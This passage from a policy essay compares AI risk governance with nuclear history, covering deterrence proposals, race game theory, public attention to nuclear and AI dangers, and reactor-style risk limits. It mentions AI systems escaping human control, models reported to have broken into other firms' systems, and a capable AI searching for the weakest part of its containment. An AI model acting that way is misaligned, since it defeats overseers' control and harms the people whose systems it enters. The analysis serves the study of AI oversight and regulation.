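Other proposals keep some of the Cold War's methods but drop the threat of preventive attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry better able to survive an attack. This is closer to what stabilised the nuclear rivalry, because a rival gains little by striking something that will recover. It would also undermine MAIM, which depends on AI projects being easy to disable. Hatz describes a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues under which states would threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacked their essential AI infrastructure.

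Resilience makes sense if the main danger is a war that starts because someone fears falling behind. But it would also protect a reckless project that might escape human control, so it makes less sense if that is the main danger.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND recommends mutual restraint and assurances alongside resilience. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments will accept limits only if somebody can enforce them. *A Cold War Blueprint for the AI Age*, published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, argues that deterrence can be the starting point for cooperation between the United States and China. Cold War history gives this some support. As Hatz recounts, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. But the superpowers reached that stage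 by building enormous arsenals, and two countries that each built a dangerous superintelligence might not get the chance to negotiate afterwards.

### A race in numbers

A simple game with invented numbers shows why two governments might race even though both would prefer that neither did. Each state chooses whether to hold back or race to superintelligence. If both hold back, each scores 0. If only one races and there is no catastrophe, it gains 10 and the other loses 5. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so without a catastrophe each gains 2.5 on average. Each state that races adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, in which each state loses 100.

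- A lone racer expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.
- A state that holds back while the other races expects 0.95 × (−5) − 0.05 × 100 = −9.75.
- If both race, each expects 0.90 × 2.5 − 0.10 × 100 = −7.75.

| One state's expected score | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0 | −9.75 |
| It races | 4.5 | −7.75 |

Racing gives a better score whatever the rival does, with 4.5 instead of 0 if the rival holds back and −7.75 instead of −9.75 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if both race for that reason, each gets −7.75 instead of the 0 each would get if neither raced.

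A nuclear launch is different because neither state gains by starting a war if both have secure forces. Suppose each would lose 100 in any nuclear war. If one holds back, the other scores 0 by also holding back and −100 by launching. If one launches, the other loses 100 whatever it does. A first strike would help only if it could destroy most of the other side's weapons.

The AI race is much more like building nuclear weapons than using them. Each superpower wanted more weapons whatever the other did, and the world's stockpile grew until 1986. Deterrence restrained the superpowers from launching their weapons but not from building more, and with superintelligence, the building may be the dangerous part.

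MAIM adds the threat of sabotage to the game. The threat is believable because a state that holds back expects to lose 9.75 if its rival races alone, and it would accept a substantial loss to prevent that. But if sabotage had a one-in-ten chance of starting a nuclear war with a loss of 100, the expected loss from war would be 10, slightly more than the 9.75 the sabotage would prevent.

The racer's side of the calculation supports Rehman and colleagues. If sabotage only returns a racer to 0, racing is still worth trying whenever it has any chance of getting through. Suppose instead that a ruined project leaves the racer with −3. With a probability *s* that sabotage succeeds in time, racing against a state that holds back is worth

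4.5(1 − *s*) − 3*s*,

which falls below 0 only if *s* is above 60%. A deterrent of this kind needs sabotage to be reliable and expensive for the victim.

### When the incentives change

The dilemma depends on how dangerous leaders think racing is. If each racer added more than about 9 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, holding back would score better whatever the rival did. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. Their conclusion would hold in this game if the added risk were above that level.

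It also depends on how much leaders fear defeat. If defeat counted as a loss of 50 instead of 5, a state facing a racing rival would do better to race as long as each racer added less than about 27 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Both states could then accept a combined chance of more than half. The Lowy Institute article describes this situation, which shows how talk of total defeat can make a very dangerous race look sensible.

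Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, studied a more general version of the problem for RAND. In their model, one of two countries is certain to build AGI, and each chooses between a careful pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The winner gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A careful country has a probability *x*, below one half, of beating a country that accelerates. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

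(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while the other stays careful. For example, if winning is worth 15 more than losing and accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 90%, the gain is 0.4 × 15 = 6. Both countries will accelerate if the shared harm is less than 6.

If the harm is greater, neither state wants to accelerate first, but each will still do so if it expects the other to, so trust matters. Boris Babic and Brian Wong (Fortune, 2026) describe AI competition as this kind of "stag hunt", in which hunters can either catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. The stag-hunt result depends partly on Abraham and colleagues' assumption that a second racer adds no danger. In the illustrative game a second racer does add danger, so a sufficiently frightened state would hold back even if its rival were racing.

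Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Each country can then stay careful because it expects that if one accelerates, both will accelerate from then on. This helps most when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the countries have more future rounds of cooperation to lose. If the benefit of being first outweighs the harm from the shared danger, restraint gets harder to keep up as AGI gets closer, whereas nuclear rivals have no comparable final round to prepare for.

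Leaders' beliefs about the risk can therefore matter as much as the risk itself. By September 2026, concern about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for an upcoming meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Such fear could move both countries out of the dilemma, but only if both leaders shared it, because a leader who thought the risk was 1% would still want to race against one who thought it was 20%.

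### What deterrence cannot restrain

Deterrence works by influencing people's decisions, so it can't prevent an accident. People could lose control of an AI system without anyone deciding to, whereas launching a nuclear weapon requires a decision even after a false alarm.

MAIM could reduce this danger indirectly by discouraging the projects most likely to get out of control. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a country's allies would have reason to object to a recursion. But the threat covers only projects that rivals notice and want to stop. It does not prevent a system from going wrong before it reaches the red line, or stop two governments that both decide to go ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that states in a close race will tolerate a higher risk of losing control. In the illustrative game, the chance of catastrophe is 10% whoever is winning, and threatening the other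 side reduces it only if somebody stops racing.

One reason for tolerating nuclear weapons doesn't apply to advanced AI. People may think that leaders in Moscow, Beijing and Washington are too afraid of retaliation to launch, and eighty-one years without nuclear war give that belief some support. To tolerate a race to superintelligence on similar grounds, they would have to believe two things for which the nuclear record is not evidence: that rivals will detect and stop the dangerous projects in time, and that the projects nobody stops will remain under human control.

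## Whether public attention leads to restraint

Public fear of nuclear weapons has surged and faded several times since 1945, and governments have kept the weapons throughout. Whether those surges made leaders more careful matters for AI, because Americans are alarmed about AI now but may not stay that way. The political effect of such fear depends on salience, meaning how high people say an issue ranks among their concerns. People can tell pollsters that they fear nuclear war but still vote based on other issues, such as petrol prices.

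### Fallout and the test ban

Fallout drew the first big wave of public attention. In March 1954, an unexpectedly powerful American test dropped radioactive ash on Marshall Islanders and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of the boat's 23 crew died that September, and more than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against the bomb. In St Louis, scientists and volunteers began collecting baby teeth in 1958 and found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive element that reached children mainly through milk. On 1 November 1961, an estimated 50,000 women in 60 American cities left their homes and jobs for a day to protest against testing.

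In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. President Kennedy feared the Senate would reject it, so he encouraged Norman Cousins, a founder of the anti-testing group SANE, to campaign for it. By September about 80% of Americans supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout but did not limit the number of weapons. The United States carried out roughly twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, though the later tests were all underground, and the world's stock of warheads had more than doubled by 1986. Public attention fell anyway. According to the historian Paul Boyer, 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1964. Boyer thought the treaty had given people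 an illusion of safety, and that the Vietnam War then drew away those who might have kept protesting against nuclear weapons.

### The freeze campaign

Public attention returned around 1980. Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst in Massachusetts, wrote a short appeal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The demand was simple enough for anyone to vote on. In November 1980, 59% of voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts supported it, although many towns there also voted for Ronald Reagan.

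Members of Reagan's administration then helped the campaign by talking calmly about surviving a nuclear war. T. K. Jones, a Pentagon official, told the journalist Robert Scheer that people could dig holes and cover them with doors and earth, and that everybody would survive if there were enough shovels.

On 12 June 1982, a million people by the usual estimate marched to New York's Central Park to demand a nuclear freeze. Even at the lower estimates of around 700,000, it was the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. Ten states voted on the freeze that autumn. It passed in nine, with about 60% of all votes cast, and lost only in Arizona.

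The campaign got much less from Washington. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a weakened, non-binding freeze resolution, and later that month it voted to fund the MX, a new missile that carried ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze. Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president in 1984, supported the freeze and lost 49 states, and the campaign then shrank quickly. The two superpowers never adopted a freeze.

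### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists it among films that brought more attention to an issue, and states in a footnote that the film changed both public opinion and policy.

Several researchers who measured opinion at the time found a smaller effect. William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans shortly before and after the broadcast and found hardly any change in their political views. The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman found that the film made viewers think and worry about nuclear war more than it changed what they wanted the government to do. That isn't very surprising, since most Americans already dreaded nuclear war and around 70% told pollsters they supported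 a freeze.

The film may have had more effect on Reagan, who saw it in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". The political scientist Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that a briefing on American war plans, a Soviet war scare that November and the film led him to take a softer line towards Moscow from January 1984. But in the same diary entry Reagan concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent, so he drew the lessons of both the freeze campaign's supporters and its opponents.

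### Movements or leaders?

The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *Confronting the Bomb* (2009), gives public pressure most of the credit for the limits that governments have accepted on nuclear weapons. Accounts from senior officials support this view. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that worldwide concern about fallout had produced the test ban. Robert McFarlane, who held the same post under Reagan, recalled that the White House took the freeze campaign seriously because it could reduce the number of votes in Congress for new weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev said he had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups, doctors and scientists into his own thinking.

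Other historians credit leaders and strategy. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) treats the test ban as part of a wider settlement between the great powers that was also meant to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev independently of any protest. For the 1980s, Reagan's admirers credit his military build-up, while others credit Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on weapons.

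Events that both sides claim as evidence are the hardest to interpret. Millions of Western Europeans marched against new American missiles in the autumn of 1983, but NATO began deploying them that November. Four years later, the superpowers agreed to scrap those missiles and their Soviet equivalents. Wittner sees this as a delayed victory for the marchers. NATO's defenders reply that the Soviet Union would have had no reason to bargain if the marchers had stopped the deployment.

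The test ban is the best evidence for Wittner's argument because it closely matches what people were complaining about. Verification also explains part of the match, though. Kennedy had wanted to ban underground tests too, but he and Khrushchev could not agree on inspections, and the other kinds of test were easy to detect from abroad.

The timing of warhead cuts counts against the idea that public attention leads to restraint, because most of them came in the 1990s, when few people were protesting nuclear weapons. In 1999 the US Senate also rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, although polls showed that about 80% of Americans supported it. Senators could safely vote against the treaty because most of its supporters didn't feel strongly about it.

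Protest movements seem to have been better at getting governments to start negotiating than at determining what they agreed. Jeffrey Knopf, who studied the effect of protest on American arms control policy, found that it helped push several administrations, including Reagan's, into negotiations. The outcome of the talks depended far more on who led the Soviet Union than on protest.

### Fading fear of the war in Ukraine

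Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 caused the most recent nuclear scare. The Associated Press and NORC polled Americans about it a month later and again four years later (AP-NORC, 2026).

| What American adults said | March 2022 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The war has raised the chance of nuclear use somewhere in the world | 71% | 49% |
| Very or extremely concerned that Russia will use nuclear weapons against Ukraine | 61% | 43% |
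| … against other European countries | 50% | 32% |
| … against the United States | 45% | 36% |
| … against the place where they live | 31% | 26% |
| Very or extremely concerned about North Korea's nuclear programme | 51% | 51% |
| Very or extremely concerned about Iran's nuclear programme | 48% | 48% |

The first question mentioned "Russia's invasion of Ukraine" in 2022 and "the war between Russia and Ukraine" in 2026. The newer wording sounds less alarming, which may account for some of the drop. But concern about Russian strikes on Ukraine fell by 18 points, as did concern about strikes on the rest of Europe, and the wording of those questions did not change.

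The decline seems to reflect fading alarm over a crisis more than a general loss of interest in nuclear weapons, since concern about North Korea and Iran did not change. Some of the decline may be reasonable, because a person who expected Russia to use a nuclear weapon in 2022 has since watched four years of war in which it did not. But the second survey took place two weeks after New START expired, when the long-term danger had arguably grown.

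### Why attention fades while the danger stays

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of Hiroshima in 1962. Many told him that soon after the explosion they had stopped feeling anything, though they could see clearly what was happening around them. Lifton called this psychic numbing, and he later argued that everyone who lives under the nuclear threat experiences a milder form of it.

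Research on terror management theory gives this some support. In experiments, people reminded of their own death tend to become defensive and cling to what they already believe. Trippenbach and colleagues use the theory to explain why many people dismiss warnings about extinction by AI. But the 21 laboratories in the Many Labs 4 project could not reproduce one of the theory's classic experiments. People also don't seem very numb. Roughly two-thirds of Americans tell pollsters that they worry about nuclear war, and a great many became frightened within weeks of the invasion of Ukraine.

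The economist Anthony Downs offered a less psychological explanation in a 1972 article about the environment. In his "issue-attention cycle", a dramatic event makes the public notice a problem that experts already knew about. People are enthusiastic about solving it until they learn what a solution would require, then get discouraged or bored and turn to another issue. The freeze campaign fits this pattern fairly well, and so does the shift in public concern from the bomb to Vietnam in the 1960s. The test ban fits badly, because Americans lost interest just after a success rather than after becoming discouraged. Downs also expected each burst of attention to leave new agencies and experienced campaigners in place, so progress need not be lost entirely when interest fades. SANE, for example, continued after the test ban and later merged with the freeze campaign.

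One person can do almost nothing about a nuclear arsenal, and if worrying achieves nothing, most people will sensibly worry about something else. In a 2015 review of 127 articles on frightening messages, mostly about health, the messages changed people's behaviour more when they came with advice on what to do. They had some effect without advice, so helplessness is only part of the explanation for public inattention. Similarly, the movements against nuclear testing and for a nuclear freeze both grew when they gave ordinary people something to do, such as posting a child's tooth to St Louis to be tested for fallout or voting at a town meeting.

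These explanations are compatible, and none of them requires people to have judged the risk worth running.

### Many worried voters, few who put AI first

Before September 2026, many people took the danger from AI seriously, but few considered AI a top issue. In the survey that Jain described, which the American magazine *The Argument* ran from 29 May to 3 June, 27% of the 3,008 voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

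Only about 2% of all voters both thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and ranked it among their top two issues. Another 25% thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two. So roughly one in thirteen voters who expected extinction ranked AI as a top issue, hardly more than among voters in general. Most voters who ranked AI in their top two did not expect extinction, and were presumably concerned about something else, such as jobs.

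Jain compares this with abortion. Polls had long shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights across the United States, would be unpopular, but they did not predict how strongly voters would react once the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Opinion about AI could change as suddenly. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that such a change would take a crisis.

That would be a bad way to find out, because a severe enough loss of control over AI would leave nobody to demand changes.

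### The warnings of September 2026

AI risk drew public attention without a crisis in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned publicly. Coxon wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By 10 September the post had 24.1 million views, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), and the story had reached cable news.

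Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time, senior people who still worked at Anthropic agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

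Others joined in the warning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the Pentagon rejected the warning.

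Critics accused the companies of exaggerating how powerful their products were to raise their valuations and to attract rules that would protect them from competitors. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) call the warnings vague and impossible to check. But after months of talking to dozens of people inside the companies, they thought the fear was real. The hype theory also does not explain Coxon's conduct well, since he gave up his job and accused both of his employers of acting irresponsibly.

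Polls from the following weeks found widespread concern about AI. 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Taiwanese report, states that 62% of American voters in a Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on 5 October worried that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future, and that 57%, including a third of Republicans, thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough.

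It is less clear how much of this was new. Most Americans had already told YouGov (2026) in May that AI was developing too fast, so a similar Associated Press and NORC result in September can't be attributed to Coxon. However, YouGov described concern as "rising quickly" in late September. Repeating *The Argument*'s question about voters' top two issues would be a good test, because it measures how much priority voters give AI rather than how worried they are.

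The polls closest to that test suggest that AI did not become a leading issue. The economy, healthcare and the war with Iran topped the list in Gallup's results, reported on 29 October (Saad, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, 2026). An Associated Press-NORC survey just before the 3 November election put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). Even Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about AI, told reporters that it was not most Americans' main concern and shouldn't be.

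Politicians responded about as strongly as one would expect from those rankings. Around the start of October, Trump said that several leading developers had agreed to follow safety principles, including independent audits, but 商傳媒 notes that the agreements were voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking them. Congress had still not passed a law regulating AI and was not expected to act before the election.

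Pressure from inside the industry may have done more than public attention to encourage restraint. More than 1,300 employees of the leading companies signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow automated AI development, and the companies were investigating models that had broken into other firms' systems. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause some training partly in response. Yet OpenAI told reporters on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, that it had started training a much more powerful model in late August.

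The nuclear timetable is not encouraging. The test ban came nine years after the *Lucky Dragon* incident, even though the public ranked nuclear war at or near the top of its list of problems for part of that time. If Coxon's colleagues are right about the end of the decade, the public has less than half as long with AI.

### Would people act on jobs sooner than extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners have been using the wrong message. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay most attention to things they can connect with their own lives. No one has experienced anything like an AI takeover. Nuclear war was easier for people to relate to their own lives, in their view, because many viewers of *The Day After* in 1983 could remember the bombed cities of the Second World War.

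An October 2025 survey tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed closely by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 placed it fourth of six.

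Other surveys fit this result. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers feared technology would make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, a larger share than saw foreign competition or illegal immigration as a threat.

But the experiment only ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't show whether even the best of them would get anyone to sign a petition. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs rarely saw them as a political issue, and they thought retraining was their own responsibility. The experiment also took place almost a year before the events of September 2026, which made the danger of losing control less abstract.

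The larger difficulty is that such a campaign may win measures that don't reduce the catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will create demand for rules that also reduce those risks. But voters who are angry about jobs may get a retraining scheme or a jobs guarantee, neither of which would stop a company from training a system it can't control. The campaign against fallout, which was also about an everyday harm, succeeded, but the arms race continued with underground tests.

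### Opposition to data centres

Data centres are the nearest thing AI has to fallout. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% of Americans told Gallup in March 2026 that they would oppose an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power station. *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant* (Gioino, 2026) reports that opposition to nuclear stations has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

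Opposition then grew within months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) compares two surveys of mostly the same people. Between the spring and summer of 2026, the share opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. These figures are lower than Gallup's because Annenberg's question did not mention AI and offered a neutral answer. Opposition rose as much among Republicans as among Democrats, or slightly more, and 60% of frequent AI users were opposed by the summer. Over the same months, there was no clear change in the share who expected AI to be bad for the country or the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it.

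People can turn against data centres without becoming more worried about AI. When Gallup asked opponents of data centres for their reasons, half mentioned the strain on water, energy and other resources, and about a fifth each mentioned quality of life and higher bills. Only a small share mentioned AI itself.

Unlike the fear of extinction, opposition to data centres is something an individual can act on. Residents can go to a council meeting and sometimes win. Gioino counted 69 American jurisdictions that had halted construction by May. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres became a prominent issue in several major election races that autumn.

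Bans on new data centres could slow advanced AI as a side effect, because training the largest models takes enormous data centres, but the bans would have to cover most of the places where companies can build. Wannie Park, who runs a company that manages energy for data centres, told Gioino that a developer turned away from one town goes to another. Some states have also begun to make the largest operators pay for more water and power than they use. Measures like these would address many of the complaints that Gallup recorded without restricting what companies train in their data centres.

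## What the comparison implies for policy

A government writing rules for advanced AI has to decide whether to state a limit on the risk, who should set it, whether to make approval conditional, and what to ask of rival countries. Governments, engineers and churches have faced the same decisions over nuclear technology. People would draw different lessons from that experience depending on whether they treat accepted nuclear risk as a yardstick, treat nuclear history as a warning, or think the cases are too different to compare.

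### Numerical limits for bombs and reactors

In 1942, when the Berkeley physicists raised the possibility of igniting the atmosphere, Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton wrote in a 1956 memoir that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him, reported that he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of ignition had been above about three in a million, and that it came out slightly lower.

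The figure may never have existed in 1942. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, later rejected the story and said the physicists had found ignition impossible. The story still appeals to people who want a limit for AI. In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they would lose control of an extremely powerful AI. But even if Buck's report is accurate, Compton chose his limit in secret, and nobody outside the project could object to it.

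Reactor regulators eventually published their limits. In 1954, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to give the public "adequate protection" and left it to decide what that meant. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), nobody could calculate reactors' overall risk until a 1975 study introduced a method. Until then, regulators made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and required several layers of protection. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC's advisers, the industry and Chauncey Starr all proposed numbers, and the NRC adopted its final goals in 1986.

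| Source | What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compton, according to Buck | Igniting the atmosphere | 3 in a million, once |
| Atomic Energy Commission staff, 1973 | Serious accident at one reactor | 1 in a million a year |
| Atomic Industrial Forum, 1981 | Death of the person most exposed to a plant | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Starr, 1981 | Death of any one person | 1 in 10,000 a year |
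| NRC, 1986 | Prompt death of an average person within a mile | About 1 in 2 million a year |
| NRC, 1986 | Death from cancer of an average person within ten miles | About 2 in a million a year |
| NRC, subsidiary goal | Severe damage to one reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 a year |

Under the NRC's two limits on deaths, a nuclear plant may add no more than 0.1% to the risk Americans already face of dying from other accidents, or from cancer with other causes. The table converts these percentages into yearly figures using death rates from the 1980s.

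Starr's limit in the table is an upper bound. He also proposed a much lower target for designers, so that the gap would allow for errors in the calculations. Khlaaf and Myers West quote this target as 10⁻⁸, or 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but 0.1 in a million is 10⁻⁷. The inconsistency is already in the abstract of Starr (1981), *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which gives both values, and the NRC's history repeats them.

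Starr also describes the target as about a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone. Lightning, floods and tornadoes kill very roughly one American in a million each year, so he probably meant 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸), though the abstract alone isn't enough to be sure.

### A 5% risk by the reactor standard

Suppose an AI project has a 5% chance of killing everyone over ten years. Spread evenly, that gives each person a yearly risk of about 5 in 1,000:

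1 − 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.005.

The project's risk is about 50 times Starr's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. It is 50,000 or 500,000 times his design target, depending on which value he meant. The project would meet even the upper limit only if its chance of killing everyone over the ten years were about 0.1% or less.

The same calculation is a problem for the yardstick view because, if the following estimates are roughly right, nuclear arsenals fail a standard that Starr proposed for nuclear power stations. Ord puts the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 0.05% a year. If such a war would kill 5 billion of the world's 8 billion people, as Shulman and Thornley assume, each person's average risk of being killed is about 3 in 10,000 a year, three times Starr's upper limit. With Hellman's estimate of 1% a year, the risk is about 60 times the limit.

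The NRC's method of comparison is also much stricter than the yardstick view. The NRC used existing dangers as a benchmark but allowed nuclear power to add only a thousandth to them. If AI's risk were limited to a thousandth of the risk of nuclear war, the limit would be between about 1 in 2 million a year, using Ord's estimate of the risk of war, and 1 in 100,000, using Hellman's.

Limits on one person's risk also ignore how many people die at once. The NRC's advisory committee proposed giving large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as about 4,000 deaths. Under this formula, the deaths of all 8 billion people would count as nearly 100 times that many. The formula still leaves out future generations, which reactor regulators did not need to consider.

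### How regulators use the numbers

According to an NRC policy paper, the agency's safety goals are for general use, not for specific licensing decisions, although its advisory committee recommended in 1996 that it derive plant-specific guidelines from them. When the NRC first proposed numerical goals in 1982, it wanted them to aid professional judgement, not replace it.

The advisers doubted that anyone could show with much confidence that reactor cores would melt far less often than once in 10,000 years of operation, so they proposed separate limits on melting and on a large release of radioactive material after a melt. If a core melts once in 10,000 years and its containment then fails one time in a hundred, a large release happens once in a million years.

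Experience offers a rough check on such figures. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about 2.5 meltdowns per 10,000 reactor-years, more than twice the NRC's goal for core damage, though the NRC did not regulate most of these reactors.

An AI regulator could similarly set one limit on how often a system tries to get around its restrictions and another on how often the safeguards then fail. Testers could measure both more easily than the chance of extinction. But multiplying the two figures would be less reliable than it is for a reactor, because a capable AI system might search for the weakest part of its containment, which a molten core doesn't do.

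### What AI rules now require

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to comply. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs). The code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have the strictest duties.

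The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the relevant part of the code, leaves many decisions to each company. The company defines tiers of risk based on what its models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It adds a safety margin for problems such as flawed tests and safeguards that users get around. It may proceed only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must fix the problem first, by withholding or recalling the model if necessary. It can estimate the risk as a percentage or use a label such as "moderate". The code sets no maximum probability for any catastrophe.

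Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the law behind the code by evaluating models before their release, restricting access to them and fining companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

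California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also relies mainly on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability for such an incident, and each company chooses its own thresholds.

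Company frameworks have also mostly based their requirements on capabilities. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, required the company to add safeguards before releasing a model that reached a "High" level of dangerous capability. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, whereas a reactor owner can't relax its safety limits because a rival has done so.

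People who use nuclear risk as a yardstick would have regulators cap AI risk at the same level, but estimates of that level vary too much to give a usable number. People who think the two cases are too different to compare would keep the capability tiers, because the tiers describe AI and don't depend on a disputed forecast. People who see nuclear history as a warning would set a very low limit and require companies to prove they had met it.

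A stated limit on risk seems worthwhile even if no company can yet show that it meets one for loss of control, because being unable to show this would be a reason to wait. Without a number, a company can call a risk acceptable without saying whether it means 5% or one in a million. But a number could suggest false precision, because estimates of AI risk depend heavily on their assumptions. A regulator would therefore need independent estimates, as well as limits on things that are easier to measure, such as failed safeguards.

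### Who sets the limit

Congress left a regulator to define "adequate protection" from nuclear risk, while European lawmakers have in practice left much of the equivalent decision about AI to the companies. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that companies still partly define what compliance and safety mean. They also choose when to stop testing, and the law doesn't require them to disclose this as a decision. The paper proposes a public list of such choices that would not tell companies how to make them.

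GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds the same problem in tests for biological risk. Companies have so much discretion that they use different methods and baselines, and officials struggle to compare their tests. Signatories to an open letter to EU leaders object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want officials to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Uuk (2026) summarises the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

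The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires a company to assign people to own each risk, oversee its management, support and monitor the work, and provide assurance that it is adequate. This could stop a single executive from approving everything, but all of these people answer to the company. The company must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, but it could apparently comply by writing that they don't.

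The NRC took longer and involved more people. It held two workshops in 1981 with representatives of industry, universities and public interest groups, published a proposal for comment in 1982, and published a revised version in 1983 for a two-year trial. Its advisers had described choosing safety criteria as a mainly social and political task. The final goals came seven years after Three Mile Island, which would be a long time in AI.

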